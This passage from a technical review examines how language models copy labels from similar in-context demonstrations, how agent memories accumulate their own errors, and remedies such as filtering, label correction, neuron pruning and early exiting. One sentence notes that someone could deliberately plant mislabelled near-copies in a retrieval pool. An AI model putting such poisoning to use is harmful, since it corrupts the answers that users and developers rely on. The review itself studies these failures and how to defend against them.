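Bodner fitted the formula to two runs and applied it unchanged to later ones. In a run with all three correct examples relabelled, the formula predicted an average accuracy of 48.2 percent and Jev scored 54.1, but the formula's errors on individual datasets reached 14 to 30 points. The extra harm from putting the wrong labels on one class was 13.2 points, about twice the 6.7 the formula predicted. Adding up the influence of similar examples therefore explains some of the majority effect, but repeated labels affected Jev's answers more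 than the formula predicted.

If copying depends on the single most similar example, wrong labels on the nearest examples should do more harm than wrong labels on less similar ones. Bodner tested this on 938 financial tweets. Wrong labels on the three nearest examples lowered performance by 6.2 points, compared with 5.0 points for wrong labels on three other retrieved examples, chosen to leave the same number of correct labels in the prompt. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the test had only about a one-in-three probability of detecting an effect of the size Bodner expected. The result gives no clear sign that the nearest label has a special influence once all the examples are fairly similar.

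In another of Bodner's runs, with three examples under the same wrong label, Jev gave that label on 84 percent of the MASSIVE requests and 28 percent of the contract clauses. Both shares were much lower when the examples were in a separate block instead of inside the option descriptions. With so many classes, chance matches would be rare, so Jev was clearly following the examples.

### Checking the labels

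Correcting part of a noisy pool helped only a little. With 30 percent confusable noise, correcting the errors in a random tenth of the pool recovered 0.7 points. Correcting those in the tenth that the program retrieved most often recovered 1.0 point, which was not clearly better.

These small gains are about as large as expected, since checking a tenth of the pool finds about a tenth of the errors, and a tenth of the 7.0-point loss is 0.7 points. Clean labels still matter. Jev lost less than 2 points with 10 percent noise, so reducing the noise from 30 to 10 percent should recover most of the loss, but that would require checking about two thirds of a pool at random.

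Bodner automatically removed pool examples whose labels disagreed with Jev's own answers, but this did not improve accuracy on the 20 banking classes, which was 80.0 percent with the filter and 80.2 percent without it. The filter probably also removed correctly labelled examples that Jev would have got wrong by itself, which are the examples that would help it most. The deletion results suggest leaving out an example when a person doubts its label. Anyone who can add to a pool could also deliberately plant mislabelled near-copies of likely inputs.

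### Agents that retrieve their own mistakes

A pool can also accumulate errors when a model supplies its own examples. Some agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) store a record of each finished task. When a similar task arrives, they add old records to the prompt as demonstrations.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. They compared four ways of managing the memory:

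| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new, only the starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judges successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match the known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The figures are success rates. The health-records and driving agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, even though their memories grew to more than 2,000 records. Storing only correct results gave the highest success rate in all three cases, with about half as many records in the first two.

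When a retrieved task closely resembles the current one, the agent's output tends to resemble the old output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience following. The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers.

In a second, stronger test, the driving agent retrieved the same records, but with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. The agent immediately did better, so errors in the old outputs had been affecting the new ones. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened as it completed more tasks.

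The break-even calculation can illustrate this feedback. Suppose that each new answer goes into memory and becomes the nearest example for a later task. If the share of wrong records is e, the error rate of the next answers is

c·e + (1 − c)(1 − a).

With c = 0.65, a = 0.74 and an initially clean memory, an agent that stores every answer has an error rate of 9 percent in the first round, 15 in the second and 19 in the third. The rate approaches 26 percent, which is the error rate of a model that never copies. Under these assumptions, storing every answer gradually eliminates the benefit of a clean memory but doesn't make the agent less accurate than it would be without copying. Storing only correct answers keeps the error rate at 9 percent.

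The network agent is the closest of the three to label copying, because it chooses one of 34 attack types. It also lost the least from storing everything, a quarter of a point. A single wrong record may have had less influence because the agent retrieves three at a time. We can't test this by comparing it with the driving agent, which retrieves only one, because the two agents differ in too many other ways.

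Errors can also return after a developer deletes the record that introduced them. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied agents that store both their records and the general rules they draw from them. A faulty rule can lead to faulty actions, and the agent may later infer the same rule again from the record of those actions.

The study tested three language models on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents that stored only their records succeeded about 54 percent of the time, while those that stored only inferred rules, or both rules and records, succeeded about 49 percent of the time. Agents that kept the records and wrote temporary guidance for each task reached 60 percent. Rules that were too general or left out useful details could also explain the difference between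 records and rules. The evidence that deleted errors return is an association between earlier rules and later ones.

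## Ways to reduce copying

Most remedies for copying change either the demonstrations or the model. Any remedy that stops a model from copying a similar demonstration's label when it is wrong may also stop it from doing so when the label is right.

The break-even calculation for noisy pools shows when this matters. If a remedy lowers the copying probability from c to c′ for right and wrong labels alike, accuracy changes by

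(c − c′)(e + a − 1),

where e is the label noise and a is the model's accuracy when it doesn't copy. Suppose that a = 0.74 and the remedy lowers c from 0.65 to 0.20. Accuracy then rises by about 11 points with 50 percent label noise but falls by about 7 points with 10 percent. A remedy that blocked only wrong labels would avoid this cost, but it would have to work out which labels are wrong.

### Adjacent sentences and synonyms

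Lyu and colleagues had nothing to lose by suppressing copying, because all the labels in their prompts were random. Their method, Z-ICL, needs no labelled examples:

1. Find the 16 sentences nearest to the test input in a large collection of raw text.
2. Replace each one with a sentence next to it in the collection. This sentence usually has a similar topic and style but is less like the test input.
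3. Give each sentence a random label, written as a synonym of the real answer word. If the possible answers are "great" and "terrible", the demonstrations use "good" and "bad".
4. Have the model choose between the original words, "great" and "terrible".

The synonyms work against simple copying, since an attention head that copies "good" promotes a word that isn't one of the permitted answers. The label could still have some influence on the model's answer, because "good" is closer in meaning to "great" than to "terrible".

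With the channel method, GPT-J had these average scores:

| Demonstrations | Six datasets that the text collection covers | Three datasets that it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 51.3 |
| Random sentences, random labels | 60.7 | 62.9 |
| Nearest sentences, random labels | 58.5 | 56.3 |
| Z-ICL | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Training examples with true labels | 67.9 | 72.6 |

The two techniques together added 7.3 points on the covered datasets and 11.4 on the others. On the covered datasets, Z-ICL performed nearly as well as examples with true labels drawn at random from the training data, but retrieved examples with true labels usually do better than random ones. Z-ICL is therefore a good option when no labelled data is available, but it doesn't match retrieval from a labelled pool.

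The direct method gave less consistent results. GPT-J's average on the covered datasets rose only from 59.9 to 61.6, and its score on a set of tweets fell from 32.3 to 20.5. It scored 39.5 on the tweets without demonstrations.

Lyu and colleagues also tested the techniques separately. Adjacent sentences worked better than the nearest ones, and so did 16 sentences drawn at random from the nearest 4,096. Replacing the labels with unrelated words helped, and replacing them with synonyms helped more, so the model benefits from labels whose meaning fits the task. Synonyms made the least difference when the prompt already used adjacent sentences, presumably because there was less copying left to prevent.

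Disabling the attention heads most responsible for copying helped prompts with the nearest sentences most and prompts with adjacent sentences least. It also helped much less when prompts used synonyms. This is good evidence that using adjacent sentences and using synonyms both work by reducing copying.

These results are from 2022, and the largest model tested was GPT-3. They don't show how much the techniques would help current models, many of which classify well without demonstrations.

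Calibration, another remedy that takes little compute, estimates a model's general preference for each label and corrects for it. In Liu's experiment, it still left a 40-point accuracy gap between eight identical labels and balanced labels. It is also poorly suited to reducing copying from a similar demonstration, because the favoured label then depends on the test input, so a general correction would miss it.

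### Replacing suspicious demonstrations

If most of the labels in a pool are right, looking for the wrong ones makes more sense. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for tasks with free-form answers. In one of its examples, the test question asks for the smallest structural and functional unit of living things, and a similar demonstration asks for the smallest unit of an organ. Llama-2-7B gave the same answer as the demonstration whether that answer was "Cells", "Earth" or "tissues".

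Gao and colleagues' method uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Wrong answers tend to have higher perplexity, but so do difficult questions with right answers. The method therefore compares each demonstration only with its four nearest neighbours in the pool, which should be about equally difficult. If the demonstration ranks in the higher-perplexity half of this group, the method replaces it with its nearest neighbour from the lower-perplexity half.

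The test used SciQ, a set of science questions with supporting passages. When 60 percent of the pool had irrelevant answers taken from another task, the method raised Llama 2's score with retrieved demonstrations from 29.3 to 48.1 percent. When the wrong answers were plausible ones written by GPT-4, the score rose from 49.5 to 56.3 percent.

In a clean pool, the method still replaces about half the demonstrations, since half of any group ranks below the other half. This did little harm because the replacements were similar to the originals. With nearest-neighbour retrieval, scores fell by about 1 to 2 points on four of the six datasets and rose slightly on the other two.

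The method also needs most of the neighbours to be right. Its benefit, averaged over four datasets, fell from 10 points when 60 percent of the answers were irrelevant to less than 1 point when 90 percent were.

Gao and colleagues ran a smaller test on classifying film reviews and news topics. Wrong labels barely reduced the performance of GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, when the demonstrations were random, but reduced it considerably when they were nearest neighbours, as expected if the model copies labels from similar demonstrations. Replacing suspicious demonstrations reduced the harm.

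### A cleanliness score

In *Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Liang, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need for a mostly clean pool of examples by scoring each one separately.

The first step measures how surprising the answer y is after the question x. This is the loss L(y | x), the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. The second step divides it by L(y), the loss for the same answer without the question, because a common name or word may be unsurprising even when it is wrong:

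r(x, y) = L(y | x) / L(y).

The third step allows for topics that the model knows little about, where even right answers have high ratios. It pairs the question with 50 other answers and averages their ratios. The cleanliness score is

average of r(x, y′) over the 50 other answers y′ / r(x, y).

In an example with invented numbers, the other answers have an average ratio of 0.9. A right answer has a loss of 0.9 with the question and 3.0 without it, so its ratio is 0.3 and its score is 3. A wrong answer has losses of 2.7 and 3.0, so its ratio is 0.9 and its score is 1, no better than an answer picked at random.

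Liang and colleagues then fit two bell curves to the scores of all the examples in the pool, delete every example that is more likely to belong to the lower curve, and retrieve demonstrations from the rest. The table shows the percentage of questions Llama-2-7B answers correctly with nearest-neighbour retrieval when the pool contains irrelevant wrong answers. WebQ is a set of questions that people asked Google.

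| Dataset and method | Clean pool | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQ, plain retrieval | 44.1 | 35.0 | 24.9 | 7.1 |
| WebQ, perplexity ranking by Gao and colleagues | 26.5 | 22.8 | 19.5 | 6.4 |
| WebQ, cleanliness score | 36.3 | 37.8 | 35.7 | 29.3 |
| SciQ, plain retrieval | 74.1 | 67.2 | 51.8 | 18.6 |
| SciQ, perplexity ranking by Gao and colleagues | 69.2 | 64.1 | 57.0 | 22.8 |
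| SciQ, cleanliness score | 74.7 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 75.3 |

On SciQ, the filter removed nearly all the harm from wrong answers, even when they made up 80 percent of the pool. On WebQ, it raised scores greatly in noisy pools but lowered them by nearly 8 points in a clean one. Based on a straight line between the first two columns, the filter would break even at about 15 percent wrong answers, or about 19 percent if the wrong answers are plausible.

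The filter is most likely to do harm where the model gains most from close neighbours, which probably explains the difference between the datasets. In a clean WebQ pool, Llama 2 scored 22.6 percent with random demonstrations and 44.1 percent with retrieved ones, so deleting a useful neighbour could lower the score a lot. The filter did no harm on WebQ when the demonstrations were random. On SciQ, retrieval was no better than random choice even with clean answers, so there was little benefit for the filter to remove.

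The results may make the method look slightly better than it is, because Liang and colleagues tried two sources for the 50 other answers and reported whichever did better. They also found a much larger loss from perplexity ranking in clean pools than Gao and colleagues did. This may be partly because the two studies used different versions of Llama 2.

The filter is worse at catching wrong answers when they are long. In one test on WebQ, 36 percent of the wrong answers it missed were longer than seven tokens, compared with 12 percent of those it caught.

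Liang and colleagues didn't test the score on classification, where it might work less well. With only a few possible labels, it would mostly measure whether a label matches the model's prediction. Bodner tried a filter of that kind on bank customers' questions, and it didn't improve accuracy. Chochlakis and colleagues' method, which looks for labels that a model doesn't copy, also depends on the model's predictions.

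### Correcting the labels

Kang, Song and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, 2024) correct class labels instead of deleting examples. They assume that someone has checked a tenth of the training data. They add artificial label errors to demonstrations from this clean part and train GPT-2 Large to restore the right labels. The model reads ten demonstrations at a time, so it can use each one as evidence about the others.

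With nearest-neighbour retrieval and half the labels wrong, correction raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 52.5 to 67.4 percent on paraphrase detection, from 26.4 to 36.2 percent on film reviews graded on a five-point scale, and from 50.3 to 64.0 percent on hate speech. With a clean pool, it raised or lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

These gains can't come only from removing errors. When 10 percent of the film-review labels were wrong, the corrector introduced more errors than it removed, leaving only 67 percent of the labels right. GPT-Neo's accuracy still rose from 33.6 to 36.8 percent. Perhaps many of the new errors were only one grade off, such as "good" for "great", and misled the model less than random errors.

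It is also unclear whether the language model was needed. A small BERT classifier trained on the same clean data labelled 50 percent of the film-review demonstrations correctly, while GPT-Neo never reached 37 percent on the test reviews with these demonstrations. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures are for different sentences and the classifier had seen some of the demonstrations in training. Still, classifying the test input directly is worth trying for anyone with that much clean data.

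Even a pool with only correct labels wouldn't prevent every error. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations and gave each new input its correct label. Accuracy could still fall substantially, especially with smaller models and harder tasks. One possible cause is a correctly labelled neighbour with the opposite meaning, like the "truly forgettable" performance.

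### Removing neurons that favour copying

Ali and colleagues changed the model itself. They used 400 vowel-counting prompts to look for individual neurons that favour copying, then set those neurons' weights to zero. Each prompt had two example words and a test word, all with different numbers of vowels, so copying either example's answer was always wrong.

The search uses integrated gradients, a method for dividing responsibility for an output among the parts of a network:

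1. Take a prompt on which the model wrongly gives one of the example answers.
2. Calculate the gap Δ between the probability of an example answer and that of the correct answer.
3. Scale a neuron's weights from zero to their actual values in 20 steps. At each step, calculate the gradient, which shows how quickly the size of the gap changes as the weights change.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the actual weights. Add the results for the two example answers.
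5. Put the scores from different prompts on a common scale and average them.

For a neuron with weights w, the fourth step approximates

w × ∫₀¹ (∂|Δ(αw)| / ∂w) dα = |Δ(w)| − |Δ(0)|.

The right-hand side is the size of the gap with the neuron minus its size without it, so a high score means the neuron pushes the model towards the copied answer. The gradient at the actual weights might not show this on its own, because a small further change may have almost no effect on a neuron that is already very active.

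Ali and colleagues removed between 1 and 10 percent of the neurons in one layer at a time, and kept the choice that worked best on 100 of the vowel-counting prompts. They then tested the altered model on 18 other tasks without further adjustment. The table gives accuracy before and after pruning, with two demonstrations:

| Task | GPT2-Small | Bloom-560M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
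| Next letter of the alphabet | 17% → 55% | 24% → 28% | 52% → 65% | 44% → 50% |
| "Go" to "going" | 29% → 49% | 45% → 56% | 27% → 45% | 68% → 75% |
| Singular to plural | 35% → 39% | 42% → 49% | 36% → 41% | 46% → 50% |
| Country to capital | 22% → 22% | 26% → 29% | 38% → 40% | 40% → 45% |

Gains from pruning were generally larger when the model had to apply a rule than when it had to recall a fact, and they shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. Neither removing random neurons nor fine-tuning the models on vowel counting had the same effect. An instruction describing the task also helped, but pruning helped GPT2-Small and Bloom-560M more.

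The most relevant test for label copying is sentiment classification with equal numbers of positive and negative demonstrations. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 88.1 to 89.8 percent with two demonstrations and from 92.0 to 92.2 percent with four. These gains are small, and the test included no deliberately mislabeled demonstrations.

Ali and colleagues write that smaller models are particularly prone to copying errors, which they define broadly as any wrong answers that appear in the prompt. But copying errors didn't make up a consistently larger share of smaller models' mistakes. On vowel counting with four demonstrations, they accounted for 73 percent of mistakes in GPT2-Small, 71 percent in OPT-2.7B and 79 percent in Llama-3-8B. If the four example answers all differed, 57 percent of a model's mistakes would count as copying errors even if it guessed evenly among the seven wrong numbers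 from 1 to 8.

Pruning had few side effects in most models. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 12 percent in Llama-3-8B, but by less than 2 percent in the other models. A pruned Llama 3.1 model scored 98.2 percent at finding facts in long texts, compared with 98.4 percent before pruning.

Pruned Llama models did slightly better on tasks where copying from the prompt was correct, so pruning doesn't simply destroy the ability to copy. But this makes the neurons' role less clear, since removing them seems to help the models follow demonstrations in general. An object-counting task gives better evidence that pruning affects copying. With four demonstrations, copying errors fell from 24 to 15 percent of Llama-3-8B's mistakes after pruning. Planting right and wrong labels in the same prompts would show whether pruning makes the model ignore both.

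Attempts to disable or penalise attention heads have had mixed results. Malu and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of similar and random demonstrations, which kept the benefit of similar demonstrations, but they measured a different kind of copying.

### Answering from an earlier layer

Wrong labels in the demonstrations often affect predictions in the middle layers less than the final answer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses this to limit the harm without changing any weights. After each layer, the method checks the probability of the most likely label. If it exceeds a threshold λ, the model stops and gives that label. If no layer passes the threshold, the model answers again without the demonstrations.

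They tested this on eight classification tasks with Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. For most tasks, some thresholds kept at least 95 percent of the accuracy gained from correct demonstrations and still did better than the full model when the demonstrations were wrong. The researchers kept the test input out of the demonstrations, so the results don't cover cases where a demonstration identical to the test input is deliberately included.

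A user has to choose the threshold λ without knowing which prompts contain wrong labels. Wynn and colleagues choose it using prompts whose correct answers are known. For each prompt, they subtract the model's error without demonstrations from its error with them. They then use a statistical test to choose a λ that, with high probability, keeps the average difference below a limit the user sets. A stricter limit gives more protection but may reduce the benefit of good demonstrations.

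This guarantee holds only on average, and only if future prompts resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. If demonstrations raise accuracy by 10 points on half the prompts and lower it by 10 points on the other half, the average change is zero, so the method meets a limit of zero average loss. Users who need protection on the prompts where demonstrations lower accuracy would have to choose the threshold using only those prompts, and would probably lose more of the benefit on prompts where demonstrations help.
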